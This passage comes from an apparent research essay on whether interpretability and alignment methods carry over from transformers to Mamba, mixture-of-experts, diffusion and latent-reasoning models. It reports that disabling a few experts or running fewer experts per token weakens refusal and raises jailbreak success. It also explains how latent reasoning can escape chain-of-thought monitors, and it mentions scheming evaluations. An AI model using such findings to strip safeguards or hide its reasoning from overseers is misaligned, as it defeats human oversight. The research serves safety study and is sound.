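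The separation of harmfulness from refusal also affects how to interpret the transported probes. Bosco and Srinivasan trained these probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the high AUROCs are evidence about recognizing harm. They found that amplifying the probe's own direction didn't control refusal. To control it, they had to use the difference between averages, which came from the whole prompt and so may mix harmfulness with refusal.

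Bosco and Srinivasan detected harmful prompts with an AUROC of 1.00 from the activations of Codestral-Mamba, a Mamba-2 model for writing code. But the model had received little safety training and rarely refused. Steering along its refusal direction didn't make it refuse at any strength that left the text readable. A model can evidently learn to represent harm without learning to refuse, and whether it refuses seems to depend on its training rather than on whether it has Mamba layers.

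Researchers could test harm recognition and refusal separately by estimating one direction at the end of the instruction and another at the tokens that follow, in both Llama and Falcon-Mamba. In Falcon-Mamba, information about the request has to reach those later tokens through the convolution and the state, so the step from recognising harm to refusing could work differently even if both directions are present. To rule out shared training data as the reason for any similarity, they could fine-tune Pythia-2.8b on one set of refusals and Mamba-2.8b on another, separately written set, then compare the directions in this pair with those in two Pythia models, one fine-tuned on each set.

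## Mixture-of-experts, diffusion and latent-reasoning models

A language model can be harder to study even if it keeps its attention layers. Mixture-of-experts models use different components for different tokens, diffusion models fill in a text over many steps, and latent-reasoning models do some of their reasoning without producing it as text. Ten of the eleven leading open-weight models described earlier are already mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

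### How a router chooses experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP in a transformer block with several smaller ones, called experts. A small network called the router scores every expert for the current vector x, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

g = softmax(Wx)

The layer then runs only the k experts with the largest weights and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

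Suppose the router gives four experts the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 at "Jordan", and k is 2. The weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the layer runs only the first two experts. Some models rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27. The router may select a different pair at "played".

The residual stream in a mixture-of-experts model works as it does in a dense transformer, so researchers can still train probes on it and add steering vectors to it. Circuits are harder to study, because a circuit found on one prompt may run through experts that the next prompt doesn't use, and the number of possible expert combinations is very large.

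| Model | Mixture-of-experts layers | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Possible selections per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 28 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | 60 | 4 | 487,635 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 4.4 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 1.4 trillion |

Qwen3-30B-A3B can route a single token through its 48 layers in about 10⁵⁸³ ways. Researchers don't have to test every route, but they do have to consider 6,144 experts, whereas an ordinary transformer of the same depth has 48 MLPs.

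Activation patching also becomes harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a patched value can change which experts later layers select. If two experts have scores of 1.00 and 0.99 and only one can run, a tiny change in the residual stream could replace one MLP with another. The measured effect then includes both the patched information and the rerouting. A researcher could separate them by repeating the patch while keeping the original expert choices in later layers.

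### What experts specialise in

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested whether experts specialize by subject, as their name suggests, with one MLP handling medicine and another mathematics. They studied OLMoE and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For each expert in one late layer, they took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert. They then sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 groups by meaning.

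Each expert's 20 features fell into an average of 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in GPT-OSS-20B, compared with one group if each expert had a single subject and about 16.6 if the features were random. An expert's features are therefore related more often than chance would predict, but they still cover many unrelated subjects.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that training encourages each expert to handle a mix of unrelated subjects. Developers usually penalise a router that sends too many tokens to the same expert, so if a batch of training text is mostly about medicine, the router has to spread the medical tokens over many experts. Unrelated subjects can share an expert with little interference because they rarely occur together.

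*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), by contrast, reports that experts represent individual features more cleanly than ordinary MLPs do and organise around coherent combinations of features. The two results are partly compatible, because an expert could keep its features well separated internally even if the router sends it a mixture of legal terms, brackets and place names. But a researcher still couldn't assume that the label "law" explains what that expert does.

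Descriptions based on several features worked better than single labels. A language model that used the multi-feature descriptions to predict which tokens GPT-OSS-20B would route to an expert scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on the tokens an expert usually receives. Much of the routing remains unexplained.

### Whether safety depends on a few experts

If refusal depended on a few experts, researchers could monitor them closely, but damage to them could also remove much of a model's safety training. In *SAFEx*, Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025) give the strongest evidence for such concentration. They identified experts that were often active on ordinary harmful requests but not on jailbroken versions of the same requests, then disabled those experts.

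| Model | Experts disabled | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

The 12 disabled experts are only 0.2% of the total in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so a fall of 22 percentage points in refusals is large. But most refusals remained in every model. The researchers also report no test of disabling the same number of randomly chosen experts. In the closest comparison, disabling 15 experts selected by a simpler method lowered refusals in Qwen3 by only 7 points. The choice of experts therefore matters, but frequently used experts might be important for many kinds of answers, including refusals.

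Lai and colleagues also argue that mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks than ordinary ones. Jailbreaks lowered refusals by 48.4 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 27.8 points in Qwen3-32B, which has no experts. The two models are similar in total size, but the first uses about 3 billion parameters per token and the second uses all 32 billion, so the difference could come from the amount of computation rather than from routing.

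In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found that refusal was more spread out. They first applied the method Arditi and colleagues used on ordinary transformers to GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral and OLMoE. Steering along a refusal direction in the residual stream strongly affected refusal in all three, so both the method and the finding transfer to models with routing.

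The researchers then computed a separate direction from each expert's output. A direction from one expert recovered 78% of the full steering effect on average when they chose the best layer and token position, but only 54% at the location that worked best for the full method. Signals about refusal therefore exist in many places, and some experts carry more than others.

Marbut and colleagues computed the directions by making every expert process every token, including tokens the router would normally send elsewhere. An expert's output depends on the residual stream it receives, which may already contain the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The expert could be passing that difference on, so the 78% doesn't mean that a single expert produces most of a refusal.

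Routing statistics did not reliably predict which experts would give the best steering directions. In GPT-OSS-20B, experts that the router chose much more often for harmful prompts gave better directions than random experts, but this was not true in Mixtral or OLMoE. *RASET* (2026) reports that a model used almost the same experts when it processed a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request. Routing may depend more on a request's topic than on whether the model refuses it, which could explain why the statistics were unreliable.

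#### Running fewer experts

Companies that run mixture-of-experts models sometimes reduce the number of experts per token to save time. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects refusal in nine models. The weights and training data stay the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of a design change unusually well.

When researchers kept about two thirds of the selected experts and used a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse, the share of harmful requests that Qwen1.5-MoE answered rose from 46.6% to 65.0%. The share rose by 9.5 percentage points in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by less than two points in all three models. Rerunning the unmodified models never changed the share of harmful requests answered by more than 2.75 points, so the increases are too large to be ordinary noise.

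The other six models showed no significant increase, and Qwen3-30B-A3B and Moonlight became safer. Refusal therefore isn't fragile in every mixture-of-experts model. One possible reason for the difference is whether a model rescales its weights, as described above. In the earlier example, removing the second expert without rescaling leaves a total weight of 0.64 instead of 0.88, so the whole layer contributes less. None of the three affected models rescales its weights, but neither do two of the unaffected ones, so this can't be the full explanation.

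The timing of the reduction mattered. When Potraghloo and colleagues ran all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that, the same jailbreak changed the rate of harmful answers by between −2.1 and +1.3 points. In these models, the decision to refuse seems to depend mostly on computation at the start of the answer. A safety evaluation of the full model may therefore not apply to a version that has identical weights but runs fewer experts, even if both score equally well on tests of knowledge.

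### Filling in masked words

A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of masked positions and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily beginning with the first word. In the short invented example below, each box stands for a masked word.

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Start | Michael Jordan played □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | Michael Jordan played □ for □ □ |
| 2 | Michael Jordan played □ for the Bulls |
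| 3 | Michael Jordan played basketball for the Bulls |

At each step the model predicts a word for every box, keeps some predictions and masks the rest again. In this example it keeps the predictions with the highest probability. By the last step, "Bulls" is already in place and makes "basketball" more likely, even though "Bulls" comes later in the sentence. A model that writes from left to right would have had to predict the sport before "Bulls" was there.

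To train such a model, developers hide a random share t of the tokens in a text and ask the model to recover them. The loss is

L = (1/t) Σ −log p(xᵢ | the partly masked text)

where the sum runs over the masked positions. A text with more masked tokens adds more terms to the sum, and dividing by t compensates for this.

Many diffusion language models still have transformer layers. The main difference from an ordinary transformer language model is that attention runs in both directions and the model processes the text repeatedly. Researchers often infer a model's behaviour from the next token, for instance by checking whether an answer is likely to begin with "Sorry". But a diffusion model may fill in the middle of its answer before the first word, so it has no single next token to check.

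The activations change too. A left-to-right transformer computes one residual vector for "Jordan" at each layer and can keep it for the rest of the text. A diffusion model with attention in both directions normally computes a new one at every step, which can differ from the last because the surrounding words have changed. A probe trained on nearly finished sentences might not work on mostly masked ones.

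### Sparse autoencoders for diffusion models

*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features each on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two ordinary transformers of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. It used the same public text collection for all four models and studied six layers in each.

Researchers studying a diffusion language model trained separate autoencoders on activations from masked and visible positions, using texts with varying amounts of masking. The activation at a masked position contains the model's prediction of the missing word, while the activation at a visible position also contains the word itself. Both kinds of autoencoder produced features with recognisable meanings, such as one for the Internet of Things and one for the letters "ht".

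Replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction tested how well the features captured the activations. This usually makes predictions worse in ordinary transformers, but in the early layers of the diffusion models it sometimes made them better. This surprising improvement isn't evidence of a more faithful reconstruction, since a perfect one would leave the predictions unchanged.

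The researchers then steered the models by adding feature directions to the residual stream. Their score combines the strength of the intended concept, C, with the relative improvement in perplexity, P:

S = C + 0.3P

P is negative if steering makes the text less fluent. The table compares Qwen with Dream, using the autoencoders trained on masked and on visible positions.

| Layer | Qwen | Dream (masked) | Dream (visible) |
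|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Dream has the higher score in five of the six layers. Wang, Jiang and colleagues describe a two- to tenfold improvement in deep layers, but Dream's best layer (0.38) scores only about two and a half times as high as Qwen's (0.15). Dream received the steering vector at every position in each of 30 steps, and this more frequent intervention could explain part of its advantage, even with the same range of steering strengths.

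Dream isn't fully independent of ordinary transformers, because its developers started from the weights of a left-to-right model, and some of its features may come from that earlier training. LLaDA is therefore the better test of whether findings transfer, and the autoencoders also worked on it.

The experiments on decoding order show how much features can depend on the step. Dream answered 8% of a set of mathematics questions correctly when it filled in words in random order, and 56% or 59% when it started with the words it was more certain about. In the more successful orders, features at masked positions changed considerably early on and then settled. Features in deep layers kept changing even after a word was fixed, probably because the model was still filling in words around it.

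An autoencoder trained on the base version of Dream worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as one trained on that version directly, except in the deepest layer studied. Researchers may therefore be able to reuse many features after further training, though reuse may be less reliable in the layers closest to the output.

### Steering at the right step

If a feature forms early in generation, steering it near the end may damage the text without changing the feature much. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) measured when features for sentiment, topic and writing style appeared in the diffusion models MDLM and SEDD (124 million parameters each), LLaDA and Dream.

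In MDLM, topic features reached half of their growth after 2% of the steps, and sentiment features after 23%. This order makes sense for a short review, where the model might fix the topic, such as sport, almost immediately and the praise or criticism later. In Dream, however, all three attributes formed in the last quarter of the process, perhaps because it originated as a left-to-right model.

Zhou and colleagues therefore varied the strength of steering over time. They divided the process into blocks and measured the share f of a feature's growth in each. The steering weight in block b is

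w_b = f_b / max(f)

If the shares in four blocks are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.17 and 0, so the model receives the full push in the first block and none in the last.

The table compares this adaptive method with steering by the same features at constant strength and with contrastive steering. Each cell gives a classifier's average confidence that the text had the intended attribute, followed by a fluency rating from 1 to 5.

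| Model | No steering | Constant | Adaptive | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2%, 2.32 | 89.5%, 2.06 | 89.1%, 2.15 | 69.9%, 1.34 |
| SEDD | 33.4%, 2.23 | 97.7%, 2.00 | 89.1%, 2.17 | 97.1%, 2.12 |
| LLaDA | 35.1%, 3.56 | 95.0%, 2.56 | 84.8%, 2.97 | 52.8%, 3.41 |
| Dream | 30.8%, 3.75 | 99.5%, 2.05 | 98.8%, 2.21 | 95.5%, 2.96 |

Adaptive steering produced more fluent text than constant steering in all four models, but in SEDD and LLaDA it also gave less control over the attribute. Among settings with equal control, adaptive steering gave better text in 82.2% of cases. Among settings with equal text quality, it gave more control in only 46.7%. Adaptive steering is therefore useful mainly for limiting damage to the text, and less for increasing control.

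Contrastive steering, an older method that doesn't use a sparse autoencoder, also transfers to some diffusion models. It worked well in SEDD and Dream, and in Dream it gave much more fluent text than adaptive steering with nearly as much control. However, it had little effect on LLaDA and badly damaged MDLM's text.

The study's results also suggest that the training objective can affect features more than the architecture does. MDLM and SEDD share an architecture and training data but use different loss functions, and their features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08. The average was 0.23 for MDLM and Dream, which have related loss functions but different architectures and a 56-fold difference in size. Both similarities are low, so a baseline comparing copies of the same model trained from different random seeds would show how meaningful the gap is.

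### Why monitors need written reasoning

Researchers can learn something from the reasoning a model writes before its answer, even if they understand few of the model's features. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, argues that reading this reasoning gives developers a valuable but fragile way to notice harmful intentions. The argument depends partly on how transformers work.

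Information in a transformer moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but never down to an earlier layer. A model with 60 layers can therefore perform at most 60 layers of computation in sequence before it produces a token. The result can be processed from the first layer again only if the model outputs a token and takes it as input. Over 100 tokens, the model can perform about 6,000 layers of computation in sequence. On a task that needs that many steps, the text serves as working memory, and at least some of the reasoning has to pass through it.

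Mamba has the same restriction, because its state carries information from one token to the next within a layer but not back to an earlier layer. Replacing attention with a state-space layer therefore doesn't remove this reason for a model to write out its reasoning.

The argument has limits, because a model can solve an easy problem without writing any steps, and the steps it writes may leave out what determined the answer. Korbak and colleagues also warned that some kinds of training could make the text less informative. They treated monitoring as one safeguard among several and asked developers to consider its loss when deciding whether to adopt latent reasoning.

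### Reasoning without text

Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in December 2024, removes the need to turn each reasoning step into a word. An ordinary model converts its final vector hₜ into probabilities, chooses a token and uses that token's vector as the next input. During its hidden reasoning, Coconut uses the final vector itself:

xₜ₊₁ = hₜ

A latent-reasoning model can feed the output of its last layer back into its first layer without converting it to text. The experiments used a small GPT-2 model, whose vectors contain 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one vector can hold 12,288 bits, compared with about 15.6 for a single token, though the model may use far fewer.

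Hao and colleagues first trained the model on written solutions, then gradually replaced the written steps with these vectors. On a logic task that required planning, Coconut answered 97.0% of questions correctly, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. On school mathematics it did worse, scoring 34.1% against 42.9%. Latent reasoning helped this small model on only some tasks, but those results were good enough to make the idea attractive.

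Jonas Geiping and colleagues took a different approach in 2025 with a recurrent-depth model of 3.5 billion parameters. It has an opening part P, a central block R that it can repeat, and a closing part C. For an input x and r repetitions,

e = P(x)
sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)
p = C(sᵣ)

where s₀ is random noise and p gives the next-token probabilities. The opening and closing parts have two layers each and the central block has four. With 32 repetitions, the model performs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation for one token, although it has only eight distinct layers.

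This model can still write out its reasoning, which a text monitor can read. But it can do much more computation between one word and the next, so it may need to write fewer intermediate steps. Coconut replaces the text of those steps with hidden vectors. If it solved a planning problem using six of these vectors, a text monitor could read only the question and the answer.

### Attempts to read latent reasoning

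Latent reasoning takes place in activations, so researchers can still apply probes and lenses to it. Hao and colleagues converted some of Coconut's hidden vectors into word probabilities. In a problem that required computing 3 × 3 × 60, the first hidden vector gave high probability to both 180 and 9, the intermediate results of two ways to do the calculation. This suggests that one vector can represent several possible next steps, though a selected example can't show how often that happens.

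The recurrent-depth model was harder to interpret. In 2025, Wenquan Lu and colleagues tested it on arithmetic by decoding its activations after each repetition. They found only limited evidence of interpretable intermediate steps, and what they could decode depended strongly on the layer and the decoding method. The model may compute in a form that doesn't correspond to words, or the decoding methods may not suit a repeated block.

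In 2026, Wang and Reid's state lens recovered unstated intermediate concepts, such as Seattle, from Mamba-2, a recurrent language model. Mamba-2 isn't a latent-reasoning model in the same sense as Coconut, but a similar lens could measure how changing one of Coconut's hidden vectors affects its later answers. Researchers would have to test the lens on problems with known intermediate steps and check that editing a recovered step changes the answer as expected.

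Even a reliable probe wouldn't fully replace written reasoning, because a person reading a plan can notice a problem that nobody thought to build a probe for.

Monitorability can also fall without a disclosed change of architecture. OpenAI reported such a fall for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A developer that keeps using ordinary transformers therefore still has to check whether each new model's written reasoning remains informative.

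## Whether alignment research should concentrate on transformers

Most alignment researchers study transformers because those are the models they have. A deliberate policy of concentrating on them needs a better reason, and the case for one has four premises:

1. The AI systems that matter most for safety will be transformers or close relatives.
2. Understanding a first capable model is the hard step, and a second will be easier.
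3. Enough of what researchers learn about transformers carries over to other designs.
4. An hour of work on another design yields less than an hour of work on transformers.

The case can survive some weakness in these premises, because they partly make up for one another. Let p be the probability that the important systems will be transformers, and t the share of a result's value that survives a change of design. If an hour spent on the right design is worth 1, an hour of transformer research is worth on average

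V = p + (1 − p)t

If p is 0.9, V is at least 0.9 even when nothing transfers. If t is 0.9, V is at least 0.9 even when transformers are sure to disappear. An hour spent on a rival such as Mamba is worth

W = e(q + (1 − q)t)

where q is the probability that the important systems will use the rival design, and e is how productive an hour on it is compared with an hour on transformers. Suppose t and e are both 0.5. Then even if Mamba were certain to replace transformers, V and W would both be 0.5, and Mamba research would only draw level. These numbers are invented, and the formulas treat every hour as equally useful, which is unrealistic for a design that hardly anyone has studied. But they show that doubts about the transformer's future aren't enough to defeat the argument.

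### Whether the important systems will be transformers

One reason to expect transformers to last is that companies have had years to find something better. After 2017 the large AI companies presumably had some teams working on new architectures and others scaling up existing ones, and the best-known successes came from scaling. A rival architecture also has to be clearly better, especially at large scale, because developers already know how to train transformers. They can often gain more by changing how they use a transformer than by switching to an unfamiliar design.

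This prediction has only partly held up. All eleven leading open-weight models described earlier still use attention, but in five of them most of the layers that move information between tokens are recurrent. The residual stream makes such gradual change easy, since a developer can add a new kind of layer and later phase out an old one. A company could go from full attention to one attention layer in four, and then to one in twenty, without any single release marking the end of the transformer.

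The value of p therefore depends on what counts as a close relative, which differs between research methods. A Qwen hybrid is close to an ordinary transformer for someone who trains probes on the residual stream, but someone who studies attention heads can't apply the same analysis to three quarters of the hybrid's sequence layers.

Short timelines are another reason to concentrate on transformers, because a new design would have less time to replace them before dangerous systems arrive. If the chance of replacement were 5% each year, transformers would have a 77% chance of lasting five years (0.95⁵) and a 36% chance of lasting twenty. Forecasters could help more by directly estimating which kind of architecture will reach dangerous capabilities first, since the arrival date is only a proxy for that.

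Someone who expects dangerous AI soon because AI systems will automate research has less reason to concentrate on transformers than someone who expects it from scaling alone. If AI systems start to do much of the research, they may also find new architectures faster. If transformers had a 20% chance of being replaced each year, they would have only a 33% chance of lasting five years. Current designs also suit companies with plenty of computing power and few researchers, and cheap AI labour could make it worthwhile to develop designs that take far more work to build.

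#### LeCun's dissent

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known critic of the current focus on LLMs. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI, a company that has raised $1.03 billion to build what he calls world models, according to *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* (The News International). He accepts that LLMs are useful for writing code, but told Wired that they are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling LLMs a dead end in July 2026.

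Yann LeCun's main objection is to what LLMs learn from, not to their use of attention. Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows* (2026) summarises an interview in which he argued that language constrains LLMs and leaves them without an understanding of the physical world. His alternative, V-JEPA, learns from video and spatial data. Meta's published V-JEPA models use a vision transformer to process the video.

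He also objects that LLMs lack persistent memory, because they work within a fixed context window and don't learn from new experiences. This part of his criticism does concern architecture, and a recurrent state is one possible remedy. But a developer could instead store memories outside the model or keep updating its weights, and either method would work with a transformer.

If LeCun is right, p could stay high while much alignment research lost its value. A model that planned by predicting video would have no written reasoning to monitor, and researchers would have to turn written test questions into situations in which the model acts. Tools for analysing attention might still work. Investors take his view seriously enough to fund AMI, but the company has given no definite date for its first world model, so there is little evidence yet about whether it can compete.

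*Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) raises a similar worry about several possible changes in future systems. If a system doesn't use natural language, chain-of-thought monitoring won't work. If it isn't a transformer, current interpretability techniques might not apply. If it is a symbolic program without a neural network, which the essay describes as unlikely, alignment researchers might have to start again. Only the move away from transformers is a reason to study Mamba now, and experiments have already shown that many current interpretability techniques work on Mamba.

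### Whether the first model is the hardest to understand

Nobody knows how to write a program that produces fluent English without using machine learning, or fully understands how even GPT-2 does it. Some interpretability researchers infer that it doesn't matter much if a method works only on transformers, because they expect that understanding one capable language model will make the next much easier to understand. They don't count earlier work on image classifiers as the first success, because those networks are much less capable.

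A related argument is that safety may require only one understandable model at each level of capability. If developers had a transformer that they understood well and that was as capable as other models, they could use it instead. But this assumes that every developer would choose the model that is easier to understand, even if another were cheaper to run.

The case for concentrating on one architecture depends heavily on how much understanding a first model reduces the work needed to understand a second. Suppose the first takes 100 researcher-years to understand and the second then takes 20. With 120 researcher-years, a field that studied them in turn would understand both, while one that divided its time equally would have spent 60 on each and might understand neither. If the second model takes 90 instead, the field that worked in turn would have completed less than a quarter of the work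 on it. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because nobody has fully understood a first model yet.

The circuit studies provide some support for a large saving. Because Wang and colleagues already knew how transformers complete a repeated phrase, they knew which steps to look for in Mamba, and they traced most of the computation to one layer. But they couldn't have predicted from the transformer that Mamba stores the pair one token late. These circuits also account for only a tiny part of what a language model does, so a large saving on them might not extend to the whole model.

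#### A system that differs in kind

People who want methods that work on any architecture often doubt that LLMs will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. If they are right, AGI may not resemble LLMs closely enough for findings about LLMs to help much in studying it. For example, a system that learned to act before it learned much about the world might have a planning mechanism with no counterpart in GPT-2.

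The earlier move from image networks to language models suggests that the field's general aims would carry over to a new architecture. But that move took several years, and researchers might not have that long if dangerous systems are coming soon.

#### Architecture as a test of the method

Testing a method on a second architecture can also show whether it has found what a model learned or only a detail of how the transformer implements it. For example, "find the earlier 'Harry' and copy the word after it" could describe a computation in many kinds of network, but "the fifth head in layer 6 attends to this position" can only describe a network with attention heads.

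Suppose researchers think it equally likely that their account describes a learned algorithm or an artefact of attention. They expect a real algorithm to appear in Mamba 70% of the time, and an artefact to appear to do so 10% of the time. If they find it in Mamba, the probability that the algorithm is real rises to

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) ≈ 0.88

If they don't find it, the probability falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25. Either result would change how much they relied on the account, even if nobody deployed a Mamba model.

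Someone who believes that understanding the first model is the hard step can accept this. It gives researchers a reason to run occasional checks on Mamba while they keep trying to understand a transformer. However, a method that works on every architecture isn't necessarily good. Counting how often a model outputs each word works on all of them but explains almost nothing about the computation.

The argument also doesn't establish which model researchers should study first. If the first success is what matters, they should pick whichever capable model is easiest to understand, and some who have studied recurrent networks find them easier to understand than transformers. The main reason to begin with a transformer is that tools and results already exist for it.

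### How much carries over

An older forecast was much more pessimistic about transfer. According to it, only the discussion of superposition in Anthropic's 2022 interpretability papers had a chance of generalising beyond transformers. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

A small example shows why superposition seemed the best candidate. Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

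d₁ = (1, 0)
d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and setting negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first two features are both active with strength 2, the activation is about (1, 1.73), and the dot products are about 1, 1 and −2. The network identifies the right features but recovers only about half their strength. This arrangement is useful when few features are active at once. It doesn't depend on attention, so a network with Mamba layers could use it just as well.

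The same 2022 papers also covered induction heads, which complete repeated phrases. The forecast was about right for descriptions of components, because Mamba has no attention heads for the description to apply to. But it was too pessimistic about what the components compute, since Mamba takes much the same steps with other components. Researchers have since reported many other results that carry over at least partly, including shared features, the two sites of factual recall, and probes for the truth in models that give false answers.

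There is less direct evidence for superposition outside transformers. Sparse autoencoders find recognisable features in Mamba, as the superposition hypothesis predicts, but they could also find them if the features overlapped for some other reason.

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) gives an idea of how much similarity remains when the architecture changes. Four of its five models are transformers (Pythia, SmolLM2, OLMo and Qwen) and the fifth is Mamba. The table gives the average nearest-neighbour match at the final layer on two sets of test inputs.

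| Test inputs | Pairs of transformers | Mamba and a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.388 | 0.230 |
| Set 2 | 0.474 | 0.306 |

Every pair with Mamba scored lower than every pair without it. The paper describes Mamba as weaker "in degree and not in kind", and even the weakest pair, Mamba and OLMo, matched at least 35 times as well as chance.

The gap also depends on depth. It was largest at the final layer, while three quarters of the way through the models it was only 0.014 on one set and 0.004 on the other. The representations in Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo all change considerably in the last layer, in partly similar ways, while Mamba's change much less. A stable last layer isn't specific to Mamba, though, since Qwen's representations change least of all. The similarity before the last layer is probably more relevant to safety research, because steering tends to work best in the middle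 of a model.

The study includes only one model that isn't a transformer, Mamba, so it can't separate the effect of Mamba's architecture from that of its training. The result is still hard to reconcile with the forecast that almost nothing would generalise. But it is an average over many inputs, and a safety team would need to know whether a particular feature, such as one for deception, had carried over.

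### What an hour on another architecture is worth

Researchers who study transformers have better tools, more earlier results to build on and more colleagues who can use a new finding, so it is reasonable to think that e is below 1 for an average hour of research. But a researcher choosing what to do next should compare the value of one more hour in each area, which depends on how much others have already done there.

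If the total value of research in an area grew with the logarithm of the hours spent on it, the value of the next hour after n hours would be proportional to 1/n. The next hour would then be worth twenty times as much in an area that had received a twentieth of the hours. That would easily make up for a rival design being half as productive to study and much less likely to matter. The logarithm is only an assumption, and the first hours on a new design may go into building software that produces no findings. Still, the point applies to simple replications, where nobody has yet obtained the easy results.

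Replication can take much less work than original research. In many studies, the hard part is finding a good question, building a dataset and working out the controls, and a replication can reuse all three. Paulo and colleagues, for example, took their steering questions from an earlier study of Llama 2. AI coding assistants should reduce the work further by adapting the original code to a new model. Circuit analysis is an exception, because researchers still have to work out by hand what each component does.

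#### Influencing which designs companies build

Alignment researchers can influence which architecture developers use in the future, as well as try to predict it. If they showed that a technique worked well on one design and failed on another, developers would have a reason to prefer the first, but showing this requires studying both. A company is unlikely to give up a large advantage in performance or cost because a model is harder to interpret, so research probably has the most influence when two designs perform about equally well.

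Some writers believe that current models are a fortunate starting point for alignment. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* argues that LLMs learn to speak and absorb human knowledge and values long before they are capable enough to take over, that people can talk to them and ask for their help during alignment, and that the need for computing power limits how fast LLMs can develop. These are reasons to keep training models on language, but not to prefer attention, because a Mamba model trained on the same text would have the same advantages.

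*when capabilities work is the safe bet* takes the idea further and argues that someone who thinks LLMs are unusually easy to align may do more good by making them more capable than by making them safer. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the first superhuman AI will be an LLM, with a 20% risk of catastrophe if it is and a 50% risk if it isn't. The total risk is

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29

Safety research that cut the LLM risk by a tenth, to 18%, would lower the total risk to 27.6%. Capability research that raised the chance of an LLM by a tenth, to 77%, would lower the total risk to 26.9%.

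The calculation ignores the possibility that making LLMs more capable would bring superhuman AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare for it. If this raised both risks by a tenth, to 22% and 55%, the total would be 29.6%, slightly worse than doing nothing. The calculation also depends on a large difference in risk between the two kinds of system. No comparable evidence shows that transformers are safer than recurrent models with the same training, so the calculation doesn't support pushing transformers ahead of Mamba.

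### Applying the research to a different kind of system

Tim Hua, who works on alignment assessments at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that even if the first AI capable of taking over were quite different from an LLM, LLM alignment research would still reduce the risk. One reason is that researchers could directly apply today's methods to the new system or repeat today's experiments on it.

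He defines an LLM by how developers train it, so his argument covers larger changes than a switch from attention to Mamba layers. His examples of other systems include AIs that rely on a growing memory bank, combinations of neural networks and symbolic programs, and AIs that learn to pursue goals before they learn much about the world. Most of these could still contain a transformer. He assumes that the new systems would be at least as capable as current LLMs but not vastly superhuman, and that developers could train them to do specific things.

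Behavioural tests are the easiest to reuse. Existing evaluations for dangerous capabilities or scheming, and automated auditing agents such as Petri, need only a system's inputs and outputs, so researchers could run them on a new system. They could also repeat experiments in which they deliberately give a model a flaw and study the result. For example, they could train the new system to have a hidden objective and ask another team to find it, or give it tasks that it can cheat on and see whether it then misbehaves elsewhere.

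Hua also expects some interpretability methods to transfer. An AI with general knowledge needs only some of it for any one task, so researchers should be able to describe what it is doing in terms of a few active components. If different systems learn similar representations, researchers might even train a language model to translate another system's activations into English. He has less reason to expect steering to transfer, although the experiments on Mamba and RWKV suggest that it does, at least when the training stays similar.

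Improvements to a method can also carry over when they solve a problem that isn't specific to transformers. One example is shrinkage, the tendency of sparse autoencoders to underestimate how strongly a feature is active. Suppose a single feature has a true strength of s and a direction of length 1. An autoencoder that penalises feature strengths chooses the value f that minimises

(s − f)² + λf

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The best choice is

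f = s − λ/2

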